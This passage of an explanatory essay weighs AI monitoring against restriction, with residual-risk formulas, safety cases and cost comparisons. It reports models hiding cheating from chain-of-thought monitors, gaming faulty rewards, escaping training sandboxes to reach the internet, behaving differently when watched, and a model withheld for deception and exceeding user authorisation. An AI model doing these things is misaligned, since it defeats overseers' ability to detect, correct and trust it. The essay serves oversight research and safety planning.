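When the researchers penalised the harmful thoughts, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating where the monitor could no longer detect it.

A small example shows why. Suppose the model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests and loses 1 point when its reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, cheating always passes, and the tests cannot tell the difference:

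| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honesty, but silent cheating still earns the most. If the model tries silent cheating even occasionally, training will reinforce it, whether or not the model understands that a monitor exists.

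The developer may then be worse off than before the penalty. There are fewer alarms, which looks like progress, but the reasoning that could have shown otherwise has disappeared.

### Losing informative reasoning without a penalty

A developer who never penalises reasoning can lose the same evidence. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studies what happens when the reward for a model's answer differs from what the prompt asks for. These mismatches are hard to avoid because developers cannot perfectly check every result in a complicated task.

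They used three open models and three tasks. For each task, they trained one copy of the model with a correct reward and another with a faulty one:

- In a writing task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- In a judging task, the model compared two responses that people had rated equally good. The faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
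- In a coding task, the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but failed at least one.

Neither reward depended on the reasoning. A separate monitor read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing a goal other than the stated one.

The models learned to follow the faulty reward. Each did so in at least 59% of its coding answers and at least 93% of its answers in the other two tasks, compared with an average of 5% for the correctly trained copies. The monitor flagged only 18% of these cases on average. The highest g-mean squared for any model and task was 0.34, where a perfect monitor scores 1.

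In the writing task, the models sometimes wrote three times as many words as allowed after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. The judges rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Some of the coding models stopped explaining anything and wrote only short phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models reason about what the prompt asks while training changes what they put in the answer. Removing the word limit from the prompt did not solve the problem, and it made two of the three models harder to monitor.

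A more capable monitor helped only a little. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two versions of the score by 0.09 and 0.12 on average. It did not help at all with the biased judges, because even a very good monitor cannot find a motive that the text leaves out.

These experiments are a weaker guide to elaborate harmful plans, which a model may be unable to carry out without written reasoning. The faulty rewards also consistently favoured the wrong behaviour, whereas a real training programme may contain only some faulty tasks.

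Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that does not require developers to know what is wrong with the reward. They gave another model examples of answers that had earned different rewards and had it infer what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training with that description in half of the prompts, so that the model learned to state the real objective in its reasoning. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%.

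The training made cheating visible but reduced its average rate only from 87% to 79%. The training also caused some false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task, and required a second training run. Its most useful product may be the description, because a developer who reads that the reward favours programs with bugs can fix the reward.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

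OpenAI's rule is that graders, the programs and models that award points during training, should not have access to the model's reasoning. Under this rule, an incriminating thought cannot directly lower the model's reward. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their chain of thought, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

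The rule must also cover whether developers keep flagged examples in training. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training attempts and admits it in its reasoning in 60 of them. If developers keep all 100 attempts and their rewards, the model has no incentive to hide its cheating. If they discard the 60 that the monitor flagged, the model is rewarded only for the cheating it didn't admit. Discarding flagged examples therefore favours concealment, as penalising them does, though it may look milder. This is why OpenAI keeps flagged examples in training and leaves their rewards unchanged.

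For the same reason, OpenAI runs these monitors alongside training without holding each action until a monitor has checked it. If a monitor blocked every action that followed a suspicious thought, attempts containing such thoughts would fail more often and earn less reward. The model could then earn more reward by keeping those thoughts out of its reasoning.

This lets training reward known cheating until someone repairs the task or the grader. Developers also lose much of their ability to hold harmful actions during training, so the sandbox has to prevent the damage instead. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

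Catching harmful plans after they form is still worth the drawbacks if developers act on what they find in the model's reasoning. For example, if a monitor detects that a model passes its tests by disabling them, developers can restore the tests and reward the model only when the program works.

OpenAI broke the rule by accident when some of its training graded models' reasoning, and in May 2026 it published an investigation of the consequences. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised about deploying the models. It still gives a roughly 3% chance that the training taught them to leave out concerning thoughts, such as power-seeking goals. Both figures are personal estimates. Once training may have affected a model's reasoning, the absence of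 incriminating thoughts there is weaker evidence that the model doesn't have them.

Following the rule perfectly would not guarantee informative reasoning either. Yan and Hewitt never graded their models' reasoning, but the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning.

### Repairing the fault behind a catch

Mowshowitz accepts AI control as an additional layer of protection, but not as a lasting solution for a model known to get around restrictions to finish its tasks. If developers respond to each escape by closing the route it took, models will still tend to look for other routes, and the next model will be better at finding them. He also points out that developers have mostly learned of escapes because the model reported its completed task. They might never hear about an escape that a model made for another purpose.

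The best reply uses his own distinction. He writes that catching failures can work when developers use them to find the underlying problem. The July incident gave OpenAI that chance. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Changing the rewards could make agents less inclined to look for any way out of the sandbox, including ways nobody has discovered, whereas closing the route they used blocks only that one. If the agents had not been caught, OpenAI might have kept rewarding this behaviour.

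OpenAI tracks misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to investigate how training contributes to a problem and to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. In August, it said it was improving its reward models and reducing behaviour that exploits weak graders. But a model in training reached the internet again in September. That incident is a reason not to treat the fault as fixed, although better training may still have made such behaviour rarer.

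Developers can check whether they have repaired a fault by setting aside some of the behavior they caught and using it only for testing. Suppose monitors have caught eight kinds of circumvention. The developers could use five to look for the cause and save the other three for testing. If all eight become rarer after retraining, the developers have probably corrected something the eight had in common. If only the first five become rarer, the model has learned to avoid those five.

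Such tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching. OpenAI warns that turning caught misbehaviour into new tests may keep selecting for models that misbehave only when they expect nobody to notice. All eight kinds of circumvention, including the three the developers had saved, would then disappear from the tests but continue in work that no monitor examines.

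## Calculating how much harm still gets through

Better training makes harmful plans rarer, but some will still form, and a few will finish before anyone stops them. A developer can estimate how many with a short formula:

expected harmful completions = N × p × (1 − c × r × b)

If there are N sessions in a given period and a harmful plan forms in a share p of them, the number of harmful plans is N × p. Each plan gets through unless a detector examines the session (coverage, c) and flags it (recall, r), and the software or a person then intervenes in time (b).

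### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a year, and a harmful plan forms in one of every 100,000. Its monitor examines 98% of sessions and flags 95% of the harmful ones among them. The company stops 90% of the flagged plans in time. The safeguards therefore stop 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 84%, of the 100 harmful plans, and about 16 get through:

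| Why the plan got through | Plans per year |
|---|---|
| The monitor did not examine the session | 2.0 |
| The monitor examined the session but did not flag it | 4.9 |
| The monitor flagged the session, but the response came too late | 9.3 |

A monitor with perfect recall would still leave about 12, because the company would miss the same two sessions and respond too late to a tenth of the plans it flagged. The share that gets through cannot fall below 1 − c × b, however good the monitor becomes. This company would do slightly better by stopping 95% of flagged plans in time instead of 90%, without improving its monitor.

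Prevention multiplies the benefit of detection. If better training halves p, only 50 plans form and about eight get through.

An average can hide the most dangerous plans. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are slow intrusions, and the company stops 99% of those it flags. The other ten are single commands that delete data, and it stops only 9% of those it flags. The average is still 90%, and about 16 plans still get through, but they now include nine of the ten deletions. A developer should therefore calculate each kind of plan separately and weight it by L, the loss it would cause:

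expected loss = sum over all kinds i of N × pᵢ × (1 − cᵢ × rᵢ × bᵢ) × Lᵢ

### Estimating the inputs

Coverage (c) in this formula is the share of harmful plans that form where the monitor is running. It equals the share of sessions examined only if harmful plans are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions. If a fifth of the harmful plans formed in the 2% of sessions that the monitor skips, c would be 80%, and about 32 plans would get through. Before July 2026, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and training runs of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work, but the attack on Hugging Face began in evaluations.

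Nobody can observe p directly. A developer has to count the harmful plans that the monitor found and correct for those it missed:

harmful plans ≈ plans found / (c × r)

The company in the example would find 93 plans and correctly infer that about 100 had formed. If the monitor's true recall were 50% but the company still believed it was 95%, the same 93 finds would mean that about 190 plans had formed and 106 had got through. Overestimating recall makes both the monitor seem better and harmful plans seem rarer. When AISI counted how often models cheated in its tests, it used examples identified by hand to estimate how many cases its monitor missed, but it still presented the counts as lower bounds.

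The estimate of p also depends on which sessions the developer counts. Anthropic's first search for cases of models reaching outside systems found about one case per 47,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs, while a later, much broader search found about one per 120 million transcripts. Both rates may be accurate for the records they cover, but a developer who used the lower one to plan a cybersecurity evaluation could underestimate incidents by a factor of about 2,500. Victims' complaints would not reliably correct the count, because victims may not notice the activity. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the affected organisations had not noticed it until Anthropic told them.

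### When almost every alarm is false

The company's monitor also flags harmless sessions. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it raises about 9,800 false alarms a year and only 93 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if f is the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is very small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

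*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate, meaning how common the detected event is. The paper imagines a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are.

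Axelsson was particularly concerned about the person who has to respond to an alarm. He cited research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments with computer security staff.

False alarms can reduce b, the share of flagged plans that the company stops in time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the company's roughly 9,900 alarms would take about 1,650 hours a year. If staff had time for only half of them and ignored the rest, b would fall from 90% to 45%, and about 58 harmful plans would get through. A company can keep b from falling by halting flagged work by default, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does. A backlog of alarms then interrupts harmless work instead of letting harmful work continue.

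A second automated check can also reduce the harm that gets through, even though it lowers recall. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. Staff would then receive about 88 real alarms and 98 false ones a year, so nearly half would be real. Because the check discards some real alarms, about 20 plans would get through instead of 16 if b stayed at 90%. But with so few alarms, staff can respond much faster. If they stopped 98% of the flagged plans in time, about 13 would get through.

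The low base rate also makes a session without an alarm look very safe. In the original example, such a session has less than one chance in a million of containing a harmful plan. That reassures a customer who cares about one session, but about seven harmful plans a year still go undetected among the company's ten million sessions without an alarm.

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

The formula allows recall to reach 100%, but for some rules no monitor of a single run can guarantee this without also stopping permitted behaviour. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, shows this limit for a monitor that follows one run of a program step by step and halts it before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is evident at a definite point and cannot be undone by anything the program does later.

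Let σ be a run and σ[..i] its first i steps. A rule meets Schneider's condition if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is some i such that every run beginning with σ[..i] also breaks it.

The rule "Never send a message after reading the customer database" meets the condition because the monitor only has to record whether the agent has read the database, and can then block the next message. "Eventually restore the backups" does not, because the agent could always restore them later. A 24-hour deadline creates a definite point of violation, but halting the agent at that point would not restore the backups.

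Some secrecy rules fail for a different reason. Suppose an agent's public reports must reveal nothing about employees' salaries. To know whether a report depends on the salaries, the monitor would need to know what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and it can't learn that from a single run. A rule against deliberately doing badly on a test has the same problem, because a wrong answer breaks the rule only if the model could have done better.

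A developer can replace such a rule with a stricter one, for example one that blocks every public report after the agent opens the salary file. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless reports, so it reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Comparing many runs avoids Schneider's limit, but the harmful run may have finished before anyone makes the comparison.

Language-model monitors flag what looks suspicious instead of enforcing exact rules, so they may catch some of these violations. But if ten of the company's 100 harmful plans broke only rules of this kind and its monitor missed all ten, the monitor's recall could not exceed 90%. About 21 plans would get through even if the monitor caught every other plan it examined.

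### Safeguards that miss the same plans

OpenAI organises its protections into four layers so that if one fails, others can help prevent the harm, limit its consequences or raise an alert. A layer adds more protection if it catches plans that the others miss.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each miss 5% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, a harmful plan gets past all three 0.05³ of the time, or once in 8,000. But if 1% of harmful plans have some feature that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, which is 80 times as high. Making each safeguard better at catching harmful plans without that feature would hardly lower the combined rate.

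With two monitors, the developer can express the overlap as a correlation, ρ. If each misses a share m of harmful plans:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two safeguards each miss 5% of harmful plans, 0.25% of harmful plans get past both when their errors are independent, and 5% do when they always miss the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 1.7% get past both, nearly seven times the independent figure. Developers therefore need to test safeguards together on the same harmful cases, because multiplying separately measured miss rates assumes that the errors are uncorrelated.

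The common cause may lie outside the models. SC Media reports that the testing firm Irregular found that the same issue in one evaluation scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed. Anyone who counted those incidents as independent would have misjudged the number of faults and how to prevent them.

Axelsson also asked how anyone could be sure that combined safeguards were not weaker than one alone. A combination can be weaker if the extra alarms slow the response. Suppose the company adds a second monitor with the same recall and independent errors, and lets either monitor raise an alarm. Recall rises to 99.75%. But if the extra false alarms reduce the share of flagged plans that staff stop in time from 90% to 80%, about 22 plans get through instead of 16.

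Prevention and detection can also overlap by stopping the same plans. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful plans are clumsy and 50 are subtle. Of the plans it examines, the monitor flags all the clumsy ones and 90% of the subtle ones. Training that eliminates only the clumsy plans halves p, but it also lowers the monitor's average recall to 90%. About ten plans then get through, instead of the eight the formula predicts if recall stays the same.

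### How much a test can prove

A monitor that catches every case in testing may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, its chance of catching every case in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 tests, that chance is about 5%, so 300 tests without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n tests without a miss show that the rate is below roughly 3/n, so a developer needs about 3,000 such tests to show that it is below 0.1%.

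OpenAI evaluated its monitor for long tasks by replaying a small set of past misconduct cases. If such a set contained 20 serious cases and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate could still be about 14%.

Testing how often a model forms harmful plans is harder still. A developer would need about 30 million representative sessions without a catastrophic plan to show that such plans form in fewer than one session in 10 million. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise these plans. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result could be invalid however many sessions the developer runs.

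More tests also help little if the testers are weaker than the real adversary. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that one retired OpenAI monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on the attacks used to test it. In the invented example, a range that wide would mean that anywhere from 12 to 32 plans get through. The 3/n rule doesn't account for this uncertainty because it covers only chance variation within one set of tests.

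OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes, which helps make the testers as capable as the adversary. But if those models were misaligned, they might not reveal every weakness they found. Measured recall also applies only to the model tested, and its successor may be harder to monitor.

Small uncertainties in each input can produce a large one in the result. Suppose the company thinks that between 50 and 200 harmful plans form each year, and that these ranges cover its other inputs:

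| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 50 | 200 |
| Coverage | 98% | 80% |
| Recall | 99.5% | 77% |
| Stopped in time once flagged | 95% | 70% |
| Plans that get through | about 4 | about 114 |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once unless the same cause affects several of them. A model that had learned to hide its plans might worsen several at once by acting where no monitor was running and writing less in its reasoning. The company should publish the range and its assumptions, because "16" alone would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

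### When one failure could be catastrophic

For harms that a company can repair, the expected number is a reasonable guide. It can budget for 16 incidents, compensate the victims and improve its safeguards. A catastrophe that kills thousands of people offers no such chance to learn and compensate, so the developer needs a limit on the probability that it happens even once. If H is the expected number of catastrophes in a period and they occur independently:

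chance of at least one = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

At an expected rate of 0.01 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one is about 1% in one year and almost 10% in ten years. A rate that looks small over one year may be intolerable for a system that people intend to use for decades.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of one in 10 million a year on the risk of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The safeguards in the invented example let 16% of plans through, so they reduce the risk only about sixfold. The limit would be met only if plans that would cause such an event if completed formed no more than about once in 1.6 million years, or 16 trillion sessions. No feasible set of tests could show that they form so rarely. Even if the safeguards stopped 99.9% of such plans, the plans could form no more than once in 10,000 years.

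Even if this limit is too strict for a technology that could also save many lives, a limit 1,000 times looser would still require such plans to form no more often than once in about 16 billion sessions. A developer who relies on detection against catastrophic plans therefore also needs another kind of evidence, such as a convincing reason why the model lacks an ability or access that the plan requires.

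### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can check it. Buhl and colleagues divide one into four parts:

- The objective, such as a limit on the probability of a particular harm.
- The arguments that the system meets the objective.
- The evidence that supports those arguments.
- The scope, meaning the conditions under which they hold.

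Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. In the safety case, the developer has to explain why following good practice makes the risk acceptable, not just show that they followed it.

The invented company might set a limit of 20 successful harmful plans a year. Its central estimate of 16 would meet this limit, but its pessimistic estimate of 114 would not. The company would then have to defend its inputs, gather better evidence or strengthen its safeguards. It would also have to specify the model, workload and monitor version that the estimate applies to. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in the model's abilities and has to prepare a new safety case once the model exceeds that amount.

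OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

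Several of OpenAI's guidelines would improve the inputs to the formula. The Indian Express lists live monitoring with high recall, which increases r, and urgent alerts that automatically pause a run, which increase b. Developers would also keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, where investigators could later search sessions that raised no alarm for harmful plans the monitor had missed. Another guideline asks developers to track how often models recognise that they are in a test and to set levels at which this would block further progress.

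In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a great improvement on current practice.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the way AI researchers use safety cases. The paper, from the University of York, draws on the engineering tradition that introduced safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly discussed arguments that a developer would make about a finished model, essentially that the developer tested it and found no unacceptable danger. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made it safe throughout its design, and tests in which it didn't crash are only part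 of the evidence.

They warn that a safety case written to confirm a decision can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that makes nobody safer. One AI safety case they examined includes evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. A residual risk estimate can have the same weakness. A monitor that missed 0.5% of test cases will miss 0.5% of real ones only if the tests resemble real use, and the developer has to give reasons for believing they do.

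OpenAI's proposal addresses part of this criticism because it requires documentation during training, when developers can still change how they train the model. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by stage because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, a training method that makes a model's reasoning less informative may cause no harm in a sandbox but reduce the monitor's recall after release. OpenAI's later requirement for a safety review before a model advances to the next stage could help if reviewers of the release also examine what happened in training.

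Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more sceptical of safety cases in general. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is most justified when a company has already decided to release a model and needs a document to support the decision.

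A review is worth more if it can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Thezvi praised the company for the decision and for being open about it. This is some evidence that safety tests at OpenAI can stop a planned release, though the company was judging its own model.

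Buhl and colleagues recommend that an independent third party review a safety case before the developer's board or a regulator makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later proposed common standards that would require every company to show it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a specified capability threshold. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models. The proposal does not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would have.

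## Comparing the costs with restriction

Even a sound estimate of the harm that gets through doesn't tell a developer whether to rely on detection. Restriction might leave less harm, or leave the same harm at a lower price. Both strategies also cost money, time and useful work:

| Kind of cost | Detection and blocking | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and engineering | Running monitors on every task | Filtering data, retraining models, building and testing isolated environments |
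| Useful work | Harmless work that a monitor stops | Tasks the model can no longer do and harmless requests it refuses |
| Delay | Actions that wait for a check | Training and releases that wait for new safeguards |
| People | Staff who review alarms | Staff who decide which users get access |
| Privacy | Monitors and staff read transcripts | Users prove who they are to get access |
| Remaining harm | Plans that the monitor misses, never examines or flags too late | Plans that need nothing the developer restricted, or that exploit a flaw in the restriction |

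### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of inference, the computing a model does to generate text. If a group of agents used $1 million of inference, monitoring them would cost about $200,000 more. OpenAI added that the cost varied substantially across training and evaluation workloads, so the average doesn't reliably predict the cost for any one workload.

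The effect on a developer's whole budget depends on how much of its inference is monitored. At this rate, monitoring half of all inference would add 10% to the inference bill, and monitoring all of it would add 20%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitored. It has since extended monitoring to most deployment settings, so the total cost has probably risen unless the monitors have become cheaper to run.

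Anthropic's latest chatbot classifier adds only about 1% to compute, but it checks for a few kinds of forbidden content and doesn't monitor an agent through a long task. Detection takes much less compute when the developer can define the danger narrowly.

False alarms can cost more than the computing needed for monitoring. The invented company has 10 million agent sessions and 9,800 false alarms a year. If its agents use $10 million of inference, monitoring at 20% of that amount costs $2 million. If each false alarm takes half an hour of a user's time and ten minutes of a reviewer's, and everyone's time is worth $100 an hour, the false alarms cost about $650,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions instead of 0.1% would raise ten times as many false alarms, at a cost of about $6.5 million.

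The loss of privacy is harder to express in money. An agent's transcript may contain source code, private emails or medical records, and a monitor has to read the transcript to check it. On its Alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to analyse real conversations for subtle signs that a model failed its user, even when the user hasn't noticed. This can uncover faults that test designers didn't anticipate, but it requires reading conversations that users haven't complained about.

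One rough measure of the intrusion is how many harmless sessions human reviewers open. At the invented company, they open 9,800 a year, or about one in 1,000. Automated reading is less intrusive, but a thief can still steal stored transcripts, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Deleting them sooner protects users but leaves investigators with less evidence.

### What restriction cost OpenAI in 2026

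Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, many of the Astra workloads had still not been moved to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

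OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Restriction accounts for only part of this delay, because OpenAI used the pause both to secure its research environments and to expand its monitoring. A developer that relied on detection alone would also have had to stop to install the missing monitors.

The second pause began after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days later. Together, the two pauses stopped any run they both affected for about 25 days, or 7% of a year. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements also slow the release of models.

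A more lasting drawback is the loss of live internet access during training, which OpenAI explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its models now learn to browse in an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers live access useful for teaching web skills, but the company says that training and most evaluations don't need it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Saved pages may teach a model nearly everything that live ones would, but they are less likely to prepare it for a website that changes its layout or rejects a form, unless the training also simulates those events. OpenAI could measure the loss by training two otherwise identical agents, one offline and one online, and comparing how well they browse.

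Some people close to the work expected isolation to be very burdensome. InfoCom describes a September post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained that training requires access to many tools and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere". He doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

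OpenAI nevertheless had its offline world running by 20 September, about two months after the attack. Adler may have been right about disconnecting a whole data centre and everyone who works with it, but isolating only the environments where models run appears more manageable, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources.

Isolation also has running costs, because it has to hold against models that keep getting better at escaping. OpenAI has reserved "substantial compute" for agents that continuously search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents have found ways to escape virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI used these discoveries to contribute fixes to open-source software, so the spending also benefits outsiders.

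### The price of lost ability

Restriction does the most harm when attackers and defenders use the same ability. In a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, OpenAI wrote that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity "without severely impacting defensive uses".

A developer can reduce this cost by giving the ability only to users it trusts, but the users it leaves out may need it too. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against both unrestricted release and limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. It reasons that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models, while defenders struggle with old systems and unpatched software. If only large banks and technology companies had the best defensive tools, a small hospital would face the same attackers without them.

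The argument is reasonable, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling access widely. The argument is weaker for abilities that mid-tier models lack. If only the most advanced models can break into a well-protected system without human guidance, wider access gives attackers a new ability as well as helping defenders catch up.

A needless refusal looks much the same to the user whether the model learned to refuse or a classifier blocked its answer, but the classifier's mistake is easier for the developer to correct. The developer can change the classifier's threshold without retraining the model. Removing a learned refusal takes more training, which may also make the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

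### A break-even rule

To compare the strategies, a developer can estimate four amounts for the same period:

- C is the running cost of detection, including interruptions, review and lost privacy.
- H₁ is the expected harm that gets through despite detection.
- A is the value of the ability that restriction would remove, plus a share of the cost of building the restriction.
- H₂ is the expected harm that restriction fails to prevent.

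Detection is the better buy when:

C + H₁ < A + H₂

Moving the two harms to one side gives:

H₁ − H₂ < A − C

The left side is how much more harm detection lets through than restriction does. The right side is the value to the developer of keeping the ability, minus the cost of the monitor. If the monitor costs more than the ability is worth, detection is better only when it lets through less harm than restriction.

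Here are two examples, with every amount invented and in millions of dollars a year:

| | Coding agent, detection | Coding agent, restriction | Weapons knowledge, detection | Weapons knowledge, restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost (C) or lost ability (A) | 3.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Remaining harm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 7.0 |

### A coding agent whose actions can be undone

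The coding agent belongs to the company with 10 million sessions a year. Monitoring costs $2 million in computing and about $650,000 in false alarms. Protecting stored transcripts and losing customers who don't want their work read cost another $500,000. As in the earlier estimate, 16 harmful plans get through. Staff can restore most of what the agent damages, so each plan costs only $20,000 on average.

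The alternative is to confine the agent to one folder and stop it from installing software. This blocks 95 of the 100 harmful plans that form each year. But a fifth of sessions now fail, and each would have been worth $5 to the customer, so customers lose $10 million of useful work.

In total, detection costs about a third as much as restriction. It remains cheaper until the average harmful plan costs about $620,000, when the 11 extra harmful plans a year under detection cancel out its savings. If the agent could permanently destroy backups worth $5 million each time, detection would cost about $83 million and restriction $35 million. The company could avoid both costs by withholding only the permission to delete backups permanently and monitoring everything else.

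### Rare knowledge useful mainly for mass-casualty weapons

Now suppose a chatbot knows obscure facts that would help someone build a biological weapon and have few other uses. Without safeguards, there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that this knowledge leads to an attack, which would do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year.

A classifier stops 90% of these attacks, leaving an expected loss of $10 million. The chatbot uses $200 million of inference a year, so a classifier that adds 1% to that costs $2 million, and false alarms cost another $1 million. Filtering the facts out of the training data stops 95% of the attacks. Legitimate researchers who need the facts lose $1 million of useful work, and the year's share of the filtering cost is another $1 million.

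Restriction has the lower total cost here even if the filter prevents no more attacks than the classifier, because the knowledge is worth less than it costs to guard. The filter could stop as few as 89% of the attacks and still match the classifier's total cost. It might stop fewer than 89% if attackers could easily find the missing facts and put them in the prompt.

Errors in the estimates also matter far more here than they do for the coding agent. If the classifier stopped 80% of attacks instead of 90%, the expected loss would rise by $10 million, which is ten times what the knowledge is worth to legitimate researchers. Doubling the number of plans that get past the coding agent's monitor would add only about $300,000.

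Detection may still be worth buying in addition to the filter. A $3 million classifier pays for itself if it stops more than 60% of the attacks that get past the filter. If it stopped 90% of them, the yearly chance of an attack would fall from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000. The classifier might do worse than usual against these attackers, though, since they are probably more skilled or better informed than most.

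### Who pays

A developer pays for monitoring every time someone uses the model, but pays for most of a restriction when it trains the model. Suppose filtering the training data costs $4 million once and monitoring costs 20 cents a session. Monitoring will have cost more after 20 million sessions, or two years for a company with 10 million sessions a year. A successor model needs its own filtered training run, but the developer can reuse much of the filter.

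A restriction hinders users long after the developer has finished building it. For example, a virologist loses help with their work each time a filtered model gives them a useless answer. These losses add up, but they are easy to leave out of the comparison because the developer doesn't bear them.

According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the 20% cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. Customers can still lose privacy and have their work interrupted when a developer monitors the agents they use.

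Outsiders bear much of the harm that gets through. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the July intrusion on its own systems, although it had no say in how OpenAI ran the evaluation. Because outsiders bear some of the harm, a developer has a financial reason to buy too little protection. Suppose a better monitor would cost the coding company another $150,000 a year and halve the $320,000 of remaining harm. The monitor is worth buying because it would prevent $160,000 of harm, but if outsiders bear three quarters of that harm, the company would save only $40,000.

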